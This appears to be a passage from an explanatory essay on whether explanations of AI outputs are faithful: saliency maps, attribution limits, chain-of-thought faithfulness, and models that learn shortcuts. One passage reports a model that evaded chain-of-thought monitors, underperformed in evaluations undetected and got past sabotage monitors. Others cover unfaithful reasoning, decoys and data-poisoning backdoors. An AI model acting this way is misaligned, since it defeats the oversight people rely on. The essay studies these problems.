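Heap, Ameisen and Lindsey and their colleagues all worked on language models, but the arithmetic of SAEs and transcoders doesn't depend on words. Developers could train a dictionary on the missile model's patch vectors as Bricken and colleagues did on their model's vectors. Matching the 8 billion training vectors Bricken and colleagues used would take about 7.8 million images, since each image gives 1,024 patch vectors at a single layer. If one image in 100,000 showed a real launch, about 78 of these images would show one. An SAE can reach a low average loss while representing those 78 badly, so the feature the officer cares about is among the most likely to be missing or blurred.

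With 235 per patch, as in Haiku, one image would have about 240,000 active features, and removing nine in ten would still leave 24,000 in the graph. By comparison, Ameisen and colleagues' default pruning left 55 nodes in the graph for one short acronym prompt. Most patches of empty desert might drop out, but the developers couldn't assume so, because the final score averages over every patch.

Images have the advantage that developers can edit them, for example by painting in a plume, flattening a roof or shifting a cloud by ten pixels, and check whether a feature responds as its label predicts. Olah and colleagues similarly used drawn curves to test curve neurons in InceptionV1. But InceptionV1 has no attention blocks, so their success provides little evidence about the part of a vision transformer that circuit tracing leaves unexplained.

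The Jacobian lens would lose most of its value on the missile model because it depends on an output vocabulary, and this model outputs a single score. The model's final row of weights would yield one direction per layer, and the lens would give each patch a number for its average tendency to raise the launch score. Those numbers might make a useful map of where the evidence is, but they wouldn't distinguish exhaust from glare, and the developers can already make such a map by blacking out patches.

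A model that takes in images and answers in words has the vocabulary the lens needs. When the lens researchers applied it to Sonnet 4.5 as the model processed a picture of a face, the model's recognition of the face appeared as words. They also cite work that decodes individual image patches in vision-language models. If the early-warning centre used such a model, the lens might show "smoke" or "roof" at the bright patch. The developers would still have to swap one for the other and check whether the 0.94 changed.

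| Method | What it reads | Share of behaviour covered | Check that it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Whether activations contain one chosen property | One property at a time | Accuracy on new labelled examples, which shows presence but not use |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations at one place, as a few dictionary items | No agreed measure | Steering, plus the same scores on a randomised copy |
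| Circuit tracing | How active features influence one output, with attention taken as given | Replacement model matched the original's next token on 50% of selected prompts (18-layer model); satisfying insight on about 25% of prompts tried (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | Changing features in the original model and comparing the output with the prediction |
| Jacobian lens | Words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce | At most 10% of the variation in activations; swaps redirected 54 to 70% of two-step answers | Swapping one concept for another |
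| Natural language autoencoder | One activation, as written text | One activation at a time | Rebuilding the activation from the text, which does not verify each statement |

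## When an explanation of one output is true of the model

A heat map takes seconds to compute, so the duty officer would probably see one long before anyone had traced a circuit. Suppose the developers send her the satellite image with a coloured overlay that is brightest over a white plume above the launch pad. She knows only that a program coloured those pixels, and the plume may or may not be what raised the score to 0.94. But she takes the overlay as the model's reason because she knows why a plume would suggest a launch.

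An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually caused the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that researchers often confuse the two. They give the example of a text generator trained on explanations that people wrote, which learns to produce the kind of reasons people give, regardless of what the model it is supposed to explain was doing. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge relies on it to interpret a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

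The officer can't tell whether the map is faithful by looking at it. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who could judge that would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. A faithful map of a bad model may even look broken. For example, if the missile model reacts to a date stamp in the corner of the image, a faithful map highlights that corner.

An explanation can help people make better decisions without being true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the outputs with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's computation.

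### What a gradient map measures

The simplest heat map, called a gradient saliency map, uses the same calculus as training, but it holds the weights fixed and asks how the score $S$ would change if each input number moved slightly:

$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

One backward pass through the network gives a derivative for each of the picture's 786,432 input numbers. The program then typically drops the signs, combines the three values for each pixel, and draws large results as bright spots.

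The map therefore measures local sensitivity, which can differ a great deal from how much a pixel contributed. Let $h$ be the brightness of the plume, and suppose the launch evidence is

$$f(h) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - h).$$

This rises from 0 to 1 as $h$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $h = 3$ the derivative is zero, so the plume is dark on the map, although removing it would lower the evidence from 1 to 0. Conversely, a speck of glare with brightness 0.01 and a slope of 5 shows up brightly, but removing it would change the score by only 0.05 if the slope stayed the same.

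A method called Integrated Gradients deals with the flat region by averaging the slope along a path from a baseline $r$, often an all-black image, to the real one. Input number $i$ gets the attribution

$$A_i = (x_i - r_i)\int_0^1 g_i\big(r + t\,(x - r)\big)\,dt$$

where $g_i$ is the slope of the score with respect to that number. For the plume, the slope is 1 over the first third of the path from 0 to 3 and 0 after that. The average is 1/3, and multiplying it by 3 gives an attribution of 1, which is exactly what the plume added. That is a better answer to "how much did it contribute?", but it no longer shows what a small change would do.

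### Scrambling the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test of saliency maps that doesn't rely on human judgement. They computed maps for a trained image classifier, replaced its learned weights with random ones, and computed the maps again. In one version they randomised the layers cumulatively, starting at the output, and in another, one layer at a time. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing much about what the network learned. Heap and colleagues later applied the same reasoning to sparse autoencoders.

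A second test kept the network's design but shuffled the training labels, so the network could succeed only by memorising which image had which label. Adebayo and colleagues trained such networks to over 95 percent accuracy on the shuffled data and compared their maps with those of normally trained networks.

Plain gradients passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from the last layer of a convolutional network (one that slides small filters across an image). Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative derivatives on the way back through each ReLU, failed because its maps stayed almost the same however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues scrambled. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of its values changed almost at once, but a person could still make out a bird in its map after they had scrambled several blocks of layers. The bird stayed visible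 because the method multiplies by $x_i - r_i$, which puts the picture itself into the map.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing maps to the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. A white plume over dark ground has very sharp edges, so the officer could get a convincing outline of it from an edge detector alone.

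Later work confirmed some of these findings but cast doubt on the test itself. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the experiment and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to randomisation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the task. Both plain and guided backpropagation passed when the images were built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label.

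A more serious problem, raised by Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, is that a map of pure random noise does extremely well on the randomisation test, because two random maps have nothing in common. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are also quite noisy, which may be part of why they pass. Guided Backpropagation, which failed the test, clearly beat plain gradients when Binder and colleagues blurred the highlighted regions and measured how the prediction changed.

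They also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when later layers are randomised. If the early layers don't respond to a patch of lake, randomising later ones can't make the network respond to it. In networks where each layer adds to a running sum, much of the computation also bypasses any one randomised layer. In a ResNet-34 image classifier, the class scores before and after randomisation remained correlated. The missile model has the same additive design, so if a map kept its structure after one of the 40 layers was randomised, that would be little reason to doubt the map.

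Binder and colleagues don't dispute that explanations should depend on the weights, and I'd be reluctant to trust a map that stays the same when all the weights are randomised. But if a map does change, that is only weak evidence that it is accurate, because random noise would change too. The same caution applies to newer work such as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which reports that maps from a transformer designed to be interpretable change greatly when its weights are randomised.

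### Removing what the map highlights

A heat map implies that some parts of the image influenced the model's confidence more than others, and developers can test this by removing parts. In a deletion test, they remove the highest-ranked patches first and plot the model's confidence as it falls. If the ranking is right, the area under the curve should be small, and clearly smaller than when patches are removed in random order.

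Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, ran this test on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or lesion-free. They compared several ways of removing a patch from the image. One paints the patch black. Another, attention masking, leaves the image unchanged and stops the transformer from attending to the patch.

| Order of removal | Area when painted black | Area with attention masking |
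|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |

The best maps barely beat a random order when patches were painted black, but beat it easily when attention masking was used instead. Poolpol and colleagues think the black patches, which were darker than anything in the test scans, disrupted the model wherever they appeared. The missile model's developers had also planned to black out patches, and their model might respond to a black square as it would to a scanner fault. They would do better to mask the patches in the attention blocks and leave them out of the final average.

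Poolpol and colleagues show a malignant scan in which all the maps made for a particular diagnosis highlighted the lesion. A radiologist would have found most of these maps plausible, yet the methods that produced them differed widely in the deletion test. The study covers one task and a model with only 57 percent accuracy, so its ranking of methods may not hold elsewhere.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that rankings of this kind transfer poorly between models. It compared 13 explanation methods on eight image models, one convolutional and seven using some form of transformer. The methods were ranked by how often the brightest pixel in their heatmaps fell inside a box around the main object. The rankings for different models had an average correlation of only 0.35. For Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, the brightest pixel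 fell inside the box 97 percent of the time on the convolutional network but 49 percent on a standard vision transformer. A random pixel would fall inside it about 61 percent of the time.

Checking whether a map hits the object measures only its plausibility. If a model recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map should highlight the water instead of the boat. The deletion test comes closer to measuring faithfulness, but it has its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem because researchers can measure it only through such proxies.

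### What an attribution cannot guarantee

For one large family of methods, mathematics limits what better engineering could achieve. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider methods that give each input, such as a pixel, a number for its contribution. (They call the inputs "features", which here has nothing to do with features inside the network.) Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

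- Completeness: the contributions add up to the score minus the average score on the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model simply adds up separate functions of each input, each contribution depends only on that input's own function.

Integrated Gradients has both. So does SHAP, a popular method that averages the effect of adding an input over many combinations of the others.

An example with one input shows the core of the proof. Suppose a patch has brightness 0.6 and the baseline is 0. In model A, the score rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 0.5 at the actual brightness, and keeps rising. In model B, it rises from 0 to 0.8 at brightness 0.4, then falls, passing 0.5 at brightness 0.6. Completeness requires the attribution to be $0.5 - 0 = 0.5$ in both models. Yet making the patch slightly brighter raises the score in A and lowers it in B. Someone who sees only the attribution can't tell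 which model it came from. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs.

The theorem needs two assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, which an all-black image usually does. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to vary freely outside that neighbourhood, as ReLU networks of moderate size can. Under these assumptions, if a rule uses only the attribution to decide between two behaviours, such as "brightening raises the score" and "brightening lowers it", its guaranteed rates of correct answers for the two behaviours can't add up to more than 1, the same total a coin flip achieves with 0.5 for each.

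So a positive attribution doesn't guarantee that more of an input would raise the score, and an attribution of zero doesn't guarantee that the model ignores it. But a guarantee has to hold for every model in the class, and attributions might be more reliable for trained networks than in the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on eight datasets, with ten networks for each. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed near chance almost everywhere. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images. The image experiments are weaker evidence for the officer's case than the theorem is, because they tested single pixels in small pictures, while she wants to know about a plume that covers hundreds of pixels.

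The theorem still allows reliable explanations of linear models. Plain gradients are also reliable for sufficiently small changes to the input, because those are what a derivative describes. And anyone can test a change by editing the input and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that using roughly 20,000 runs to test whether a smoothly varying model reacts to a mark made of ten pixels would catch over 90 percent of cases with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so nobody could search every possible change to a 256-pixel patch this way. But testing one specific change, such as replacing the plume with bare concrete, takes only one edited image and one run.

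A later preprint, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), claims that no ranking of inputs that tend to occur together can be faithful, stable and complete. A plume and its shadow would be such a pair. Two equally accurate models might rely on different inputs from the pair, so a ranking that is the same for both models must be wrong for at least one of them.

### Reasons in words

The missile model outputs only a number, but the centre could use a model that reads images and answers in sentences. Developers now train many such models to write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model takes this text as input when it produces the answer, so the text can influence the answer, but this doesn't ensure that the text mentions everything else that influenced it.

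Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested whether models' reasoning describes a known influence on their answers. They added a cue to multiple-choice exam questions, such as a remark in favour of one option, and looked at cases where the cue affected the answer. DeepSeek-R1, which its developers had trained to reason at length, described the cue's influence in 59 percent of these cases, compared with 7 percent for a DeepSeek model without that training. In the other 41 percent, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning still left out something known to have affected its answer.

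The rate also depends heavily on the hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 percent. A similar gap at the early-warning centre could be dangerous. Suppose the prompt includes a radar operator's note that a launch is possible, and the model answers "launch" partly because of the note but describes only the plume. The officer would wrongly count the radar and the image as two independent signs of a launch.

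Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without artificial, planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary benchmark questions and looked for inconsistencies, such as a model giving the same yes-or-no answer to two questions that should have opposite answers, with a different argument each time. Reasoning models again did better than others, though not perfectly. Researchers have also cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake to see whether the answer changes. If it stays the same after a mistake in a supposedly crucial step, it probably didn't depend on that step.

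Developers also monitor models by having a person or a second model read their chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour. A chain can be faithful in what it includes and still be hard to monitor if it omits a fact the monitor needs. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what appeared in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors in sabotage tasks. The model card called the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

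OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitors. It also reports that it saw no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often overall. The results show that a more capable model isn't necessarily easier to check through its own words, though they don't show that Astra's ordinary explanations are less faithful. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading what a model writes.

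Design changes could make this worse. Astra uses looped transformers, which run information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of their computation without writing it out as text. Safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody could read a model's reasoning steps.

### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should build readable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Part of her argument is that an explanation that always matches the opaque model can replace it, while people can't trust an explanation that sometimes fails to match when a decision depends on it.

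An explanation that imitates a model, such as a short list of rules fitted to its outputs, can match the model on average and still be wrong about a particular output. Suppose the missile model raises an alert on one image in 10,000. A rule list that always predicts "no alert" agrees with the model 99.99 percent of the time but is wrong about every alert. A high average match therefore gives the officer no assurance that the explanation is right about the image in front of her.

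The first half is weaker, because an explanation of one output doesn't have to reproduce all the others. The statement "The score falls from 0.94 to 0.20 when bare concrete replaces the plume" could be completely true, even though no one could run an early-warning system on it. Even an explanation that matched every output could be wrong about how the model produces them, since the two small circuits described earlier agree on every on-off input but reach their answers in different ways.

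Jacovi and Goldberg argue against requiring explanations to be perfectly faithful, because any explanation simpler than the model loses information and critics will always find a case where it fails. They propose asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given use, on a given model and kind of input. Rudin's alternative is to use models that are readable by design, but they argue that this claim of readability needs the same tests as any other.

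A partial explanation can be useful because one confirmed finding is enough to expose an error. Suppose the heat map highlights a single scan line as well as the plume. The map may be wrong, but it gives the developers something to test. They repair the line, run the model again, and see the score drop to 0.08. The second run shows that the alert depended on a fault, so it hardly matters how reliable the map is on average.

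Using a map to clear an alert is much harder. A map that shows nothing suspicious is reassuring only if maps usually show a problem when there is one. To measure this, the developers could finetune 20 copies of the model on images in which a small mark accompanies every launch, and another 20 on the same images without the mark. If the maps show the mark for 18 copies in the first group and wrongly show one for 1 copy in the second, a map with no mark on it is 9.5 times as likely from a model trained without the mark as from one trained with it (0.95 against 0.10). That ratio is rough because each group has only 20 copies, and it applies to marks like the planted one, not to errors nobody thought of.

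They should also ask people to predict, from the explanation alone, how the score will respond to an edited image, and to write the prediction down before running the model. An explanation that doesn't improve those predictions reveals little about the model, however sensible it looks. The deletion test with attention masking and the comparison with a scrambled copy are easy enough to run as well. All these tests need images that contain launches, or good imitations of them, because a method that is faithful on empty desert may fail on the few images the officer will ask about.

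## How a model can be right for the wrong reason

A faithful explanation of the 0.94 score could show that the model produced it for the wrong reason. The developers might find, for example, that the score came from a faint stripe pattern that one satellite's camera leaves on every picture, and that this camera took nearly all the launch pictures in the training data. The alert could still be correct, since a real launch might be under way.

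Researchers call a cue a shortcut when it predicts the right answer in the training data but has no reliable link to it in the world. A model that relies on one shows the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that answered simple sums by watching its master instead of calculating. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) describes an image classifier that relied on a watermark to identify photographs of horses. In a better-known story, an army network meant to find tanks learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. That story may be folklore, because its versions disagree about the details and nobody has located the original study.

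### Why training rewards a shortcut

Suppose the missile model's training set contains 1,000 images, and a new sensor, B, took every picture of a launch.

| Images | Plume | Sensor | Launch | Rule "plume means launch" | Rule "sensor B means launch" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 in training | yes | B | yes | right | right |
| 500 in training | no | A | no | right | right |
| After training | yes | A | yes | right | misses the launch |
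| After training | no | B | no | right | false alarm |

Both rules get every training image right, so they have the same loss. Holding back some of the 1,000 images for a test doesn't help tell the rules apart, because the held-back images contain the same coincidence. If all the launches took place in winter, snow on the ground would work just as well as the sensor, and so would the road layout if they all took place at a single base.

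A small model shows how gradient descent divides the credit. Let $p$ be the strength of the plume cue, $s$ the strength of the sensor cue, and

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = w_p\,p + w_s\,s + b$$

With $y = 1$ for a launch and 0 otherwise, the gradients of the usual loss are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_p} = \sum (\text{score} - y)\,p, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_s} = \sum (\text{score} - y)\,s$$

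If $p$ and $s$ are both 1 for launches and 0 otherwise, the two gradients are identical, and weights that start at zero stay equal. But sensor B's stripes cover the whole picture, while the plume covers a few patches, so $s$ might be 3 where $p$ is 1. Every training step then moves $w_s$ three times as far as $w_p$. Because $w_s$ also multiplies a cue that is three times as large, the stripes contribute nine times as much to $z$ as the plume.

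Suppose training stops when the two contributions add up to 8 and $b$ is $-4$. A launch photographed by sensor B then scores 0.98. A launch photographed by sensor A has only the plume's contribution of 0.8 and scores 0.04, while an empty pad photographed by sensor B has only the stripes' contribution of 7.2 and scores 0.96. Nothing in the training data favored the plume, and the stripes were easier to learn.

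### Pneumonia detectors that recognised the hospital

The best-measured case comes from medicine. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images, but in only 1.2 percent of the NIH images and 1.0 percent of the Indiana images. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

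A convolutional network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospital systems combined, and 0.815 on images from Indiana. When it was tested on each of the two systems separately, its AUC was 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. Ranking patients by their hospital system's pneumonia rate, without looking at the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined group. Much of the network's 0.931 therefore came from telling the two systems apart.

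Another network identified the source of over 99.9 percent of the NIH and Mount Sinai images, partly from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Covering the token would not have solved the problem. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital system with at least 95 percent certainty. A network could also distinguish emergency department images from inpatient images at Mount Sinai without error. The researchers learned only afterwards that the emergency department and the wards used scanners from different manufacturers.

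They then tested directly whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5 percent while varying the share of cases that came from each system.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from the same two systems | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
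| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

A developer who chose among these five networks by the usual internal test would have picked the one that did worst in Indiana. The balanced network did best there, despite having the lowest internal score. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so each figure in the last column could be off by almost 0.1, but the internal scores alone show that the networks used the hospital as a cue when it was informative.

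### COVID-19 detectors that read the markers

In 2020, many teams trained COVID-19 detectors on data in which all the positive X-rays came from one source and all the negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical detector by training networks on 408 positive images, which other researchers had collected from publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, and simpler networks had the same problem.

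Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the picture and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. DeGrave and colleagues tested the letters' effect by swapping them between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose about a millionfold for the negative one. When they instead swapped randomly chosen patches of the same size, at most 4 in 1,000 swaps had as large an effect. Because the test used one pair of images, it shows that the markers could decide a diagnosis, but not how often they did.

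The data contained real signs of disease. When the researchers trained a second kind of network to make negative X-rays look positive, it altered the markers and borders but also changed the lungs in ways a radiologist would expect. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* describes the study as an audit of hundreds of models. DeGrave and colleagues built those models from published methods because most of the original teams had not released theirs. Janizek told the magazine that changing the architecture had little effect, while better data had a sizeable one.

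### Foundation models pass their shortcuts on

These detectors are old and small by current standards. Developers now often train a small classifier on the activations of a foundation model, which has already learned from a very large dataset, usually without task-specific labels. A shortcut in the foundation model can then affect every classifier built on it.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, built a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP, a medical foundation model. Its accuracy was 88.6 percent with the two classes weighted equally. It classified every NIH image correctly but wrongly flagged 40 percent of the negative images from the other source, which were more varied. The researchers then traced which parts of two images made the foundation model represent them as similar, and found that for pairs of COVID-19 patients it was writing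 on the X-rays.

Milder cases also occur in general-purpose models. CLIP, which learned by matching pictures to captions, recognized garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner of their photographs. Adding that logo to every truck picture modestly lowered its accuracy at classifying trucks by type, from 85.0 to 80.5 percent. An ordinary supervised network tested for comparison was generally more stable.

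The same researchers also studied a model that looked for factory defects by comparing new pictures with pictures of good products. It relied partly on fine grain in the background. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the pictures, which smoothed away the grain, the share of defects the model missed rose from 4 to 26 percent. The missile model could fail in the same way after a satellite ground station improved its image processing.

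Kauffmann and colleagues blame the training method more than the data. CLIP, for instance, learns to match images to text, so any writing in the picture is useful to it. If they are right, a larger collection of images won't necessarily remove the problem. In pathology, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten models that represent tissue samples, and all ten strongly represented the hospital a sample came from. For all but one, a classifier could identify the hospital with 93 to 99 percent accuracy, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025). When a cancer classifier got a sample wrong, the cause was often the sample's resemblance to others from the same hospital. A comparison of 20 such models, cited in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, is a little more hopeful. Models with more training data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.69), though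 none was fully robust. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), researchers were still trying to train the hospital's influence out of ten models.

### Shortcuts in satellite images

Research on satellite and aerial images is more limited, and none of the work described here tested a launch detector. *Impact of Label Types on Training SWIN Models with Overhead Imagery* (2023) cites classifiers that relied on water to identify boats and on sky to identify planes. It adds that a cue can come from image noise that people can't perceive.

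After an earthquake, a destroyed house usually stands among other destroyed houses, so a damage-assessment model can score well by judging the neighbourhood. It will then be wrong about the one house that survived. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) explains that context is therefore both informative and a potential shortcut, and that test images taken close to the training images inflate accuracy.

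Testing on a distant region reduces that inflation. *Fine-tune Smarter, Not Harder* (2025) tested foundation models for satellite images on regions kept out of training. The overlap between the areas the models marked and the correct areas fell by 7.8 percentage points on one dataset and 7.3 on another. One model's representations of images grouped by region even though it had received no location data. The missile model might likewise recognise a base from its surroundings. But new terrain can also be harder to read, so the drop doesn't prove that the models used the region as a shortcut.

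Buyers can't easily look up which model is safest. In *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) argue that published work, including their own, gives too little information to tell which model suits a given task.

### Deliberate deception

An opponent who learns which features a model reacts to can add or hide them. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report for the U.S. Department of Defense, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues distinguish concealment, which makes a model miss a real object, from decoys, which make it report one that isn't there. One method uses a patch, a printed or painted pattern designed to change a network's output.

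In a small experiment on ordinary photographs, attackers who knew everything about a network cut its accuracy from 73 to 8 percent, and those who had to train a substitute network cut it to 18 percent. These attackers could alter the image files directly, which is much easier than altering what a satellite captures. Zhang and colleagues conclude that patches for hiding objects are a smaller risk than academic papers suggest, because they are hard to design and deploy, and cheaper methods such as ordinary camouflage often work better. They also recommend comparing several kinds of sensor, since a pattern that fools a camera may not fool a radar.

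That reassurance doesn't cover the officer's main worry. A false launch alert would come from a decoy, and the RAND researchers left decoys to future work. A decoy need not exploit a quirk of the network. For example, a large fire on a launch pad might fool both the model and a human analyst.

An opponent could also act earlier, by slipping altered images into the training data. If a small mark accompanies the label "no launch" often enough, the model may learn to lower its score whenever the mark appears. This is in effect a planted shortcut, which researchers call a backdoor. Ordinary test images don't contain the mark, so testing on them doesn't reveal the backdoor. *An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix* (2025), a conference abstract on arms control, lists this kind of tampering, known as data poisoning, among four threats to AI analysis of satellite images. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He,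 2026) cites several studies of backdoors in models for such images.

### Equal scores, different models

A backdoor or a difference in pneumonia rates helps a model predict its training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin-cancer network that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Those marks helped too, and the best possible predictor for that training data would have used them. But in the table of 1,000 imagined images, the sensor adds no predictive information beyond the plume. The loss is the same whichever one the model uses, so something arbitrary determines which it is.

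D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that perform about equally well on data like the training data. Write $R_P(f)$ for the average error of model $f$ on such data and $R_{Q}(f)$ for its error under changed conditions. Underspecification becomes a practical problem when

$$R_P(f) \approx R_P(g) \quad \text{but} \quad R_Q(f) \neq R_Q(g)$$

Researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier with the same design and training data. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines things like the starting weights. On the standard test, their average accuracy was 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the standard test was almost useless for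 predicting its accuracy on the pixelated images.

Two copies also gave different answers for the same picture 51 percent of the time on photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings, compared with 25 percent on standard photographs of the same kinds of object. The effect persisted in 30 copies of a larger model trained on far more data.

A medical version of the experiment is closer to the missile case. The researchers trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, then tested them on pictures from a type of camera not in the training data. The copies' performance varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. Two of the copies showed nearly the same relation between score and true frequency of disease on each of the four familiar cameras, but clearly different relations on the new one. Only 287 pictures came from the new camera, but the researchers calculated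 that the small number was unlikely to explain the extra variation.

If the missile model's developers retrained it with another random seed, they might get the same test score but a different answer for tonight's image. Training ten copies and comparing their answers would be a sensible precaution. If the copies disagreed, the officer would know that the training data didn't settle the case. She could take less reassurance from agreement, because if the loss rewards a shortcut, as it did in the pneumonia study, all ten copies would probably learn it.

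D'Amour and colleagues suggest that developers may be able to rule out bad solutions without lowering the ordinary test score. That is plausible when good and bad solutions have the same loss. But when a shortcut improves predictions on the training data, removing it should lower the score, as it did for the balanced pneumonia network.

### Tests that could expose a shortcut

The missile model's developers could keep one launch site and one sensor out of training and test on those. This would catch the sensor rule in the imagined table but miss any shortcut that also works on the held-out data. Zech and colleagues describe how a network for detecting collapsed lungs might learn to detect the chest tube that doctors insert as treatment. It could pass tests at hospitals everywhere, then fail in an emergency room, where patients don't have the tube yet. Similarly, the launches in the archive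 may all be planned tests, with fuel trucks near the pad for days beforehand. A model that had learned to detect the trucks would pass at every new test site but miss a launch without them.

DeGrave and colleagues found possible examples in their own data. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as at the original ones, so shortcuts may also explain some of the performance that remained when the models were tested on data from Valencia. They concluded that external testing alone isn't enough.

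Editing images tests a suspected cue more directly. The developers could add sensor B's stripes to a picture from sensor A and see whether the score rises. They should also make random edits of similar size, as DeGrave and colleagues did, because any edit may change the score. But they can only test cues they have thought of. If the cue is spread across the picture, as the signs of the hospital were in the pneumonia study, removing one instance may not change the score.

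Inspecting a model's internal features can reveal cues that nobody suspected. Kauffmann and colleagues didn't need to know which source each image came from to discover that PubMedCLIP relied on writing. But as with probes, finding a cue inside a model doesn't prove that the cue affects its answers. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* linked the hospital to the cancer classifier's answers by examining the classifier's errors. *DORA* (2022) points out that SpRAy, an earlier inspection method, needs a lot of human supervision and may miss artefacts that vary in shape and position. The officer's developers might notice a feature for a date stamp in the corner and overlook one for faint stripes. *SPELUNKA* (2026) notes that false associations in models that combine images and text are hard to find because nobody knows all of them in advance.

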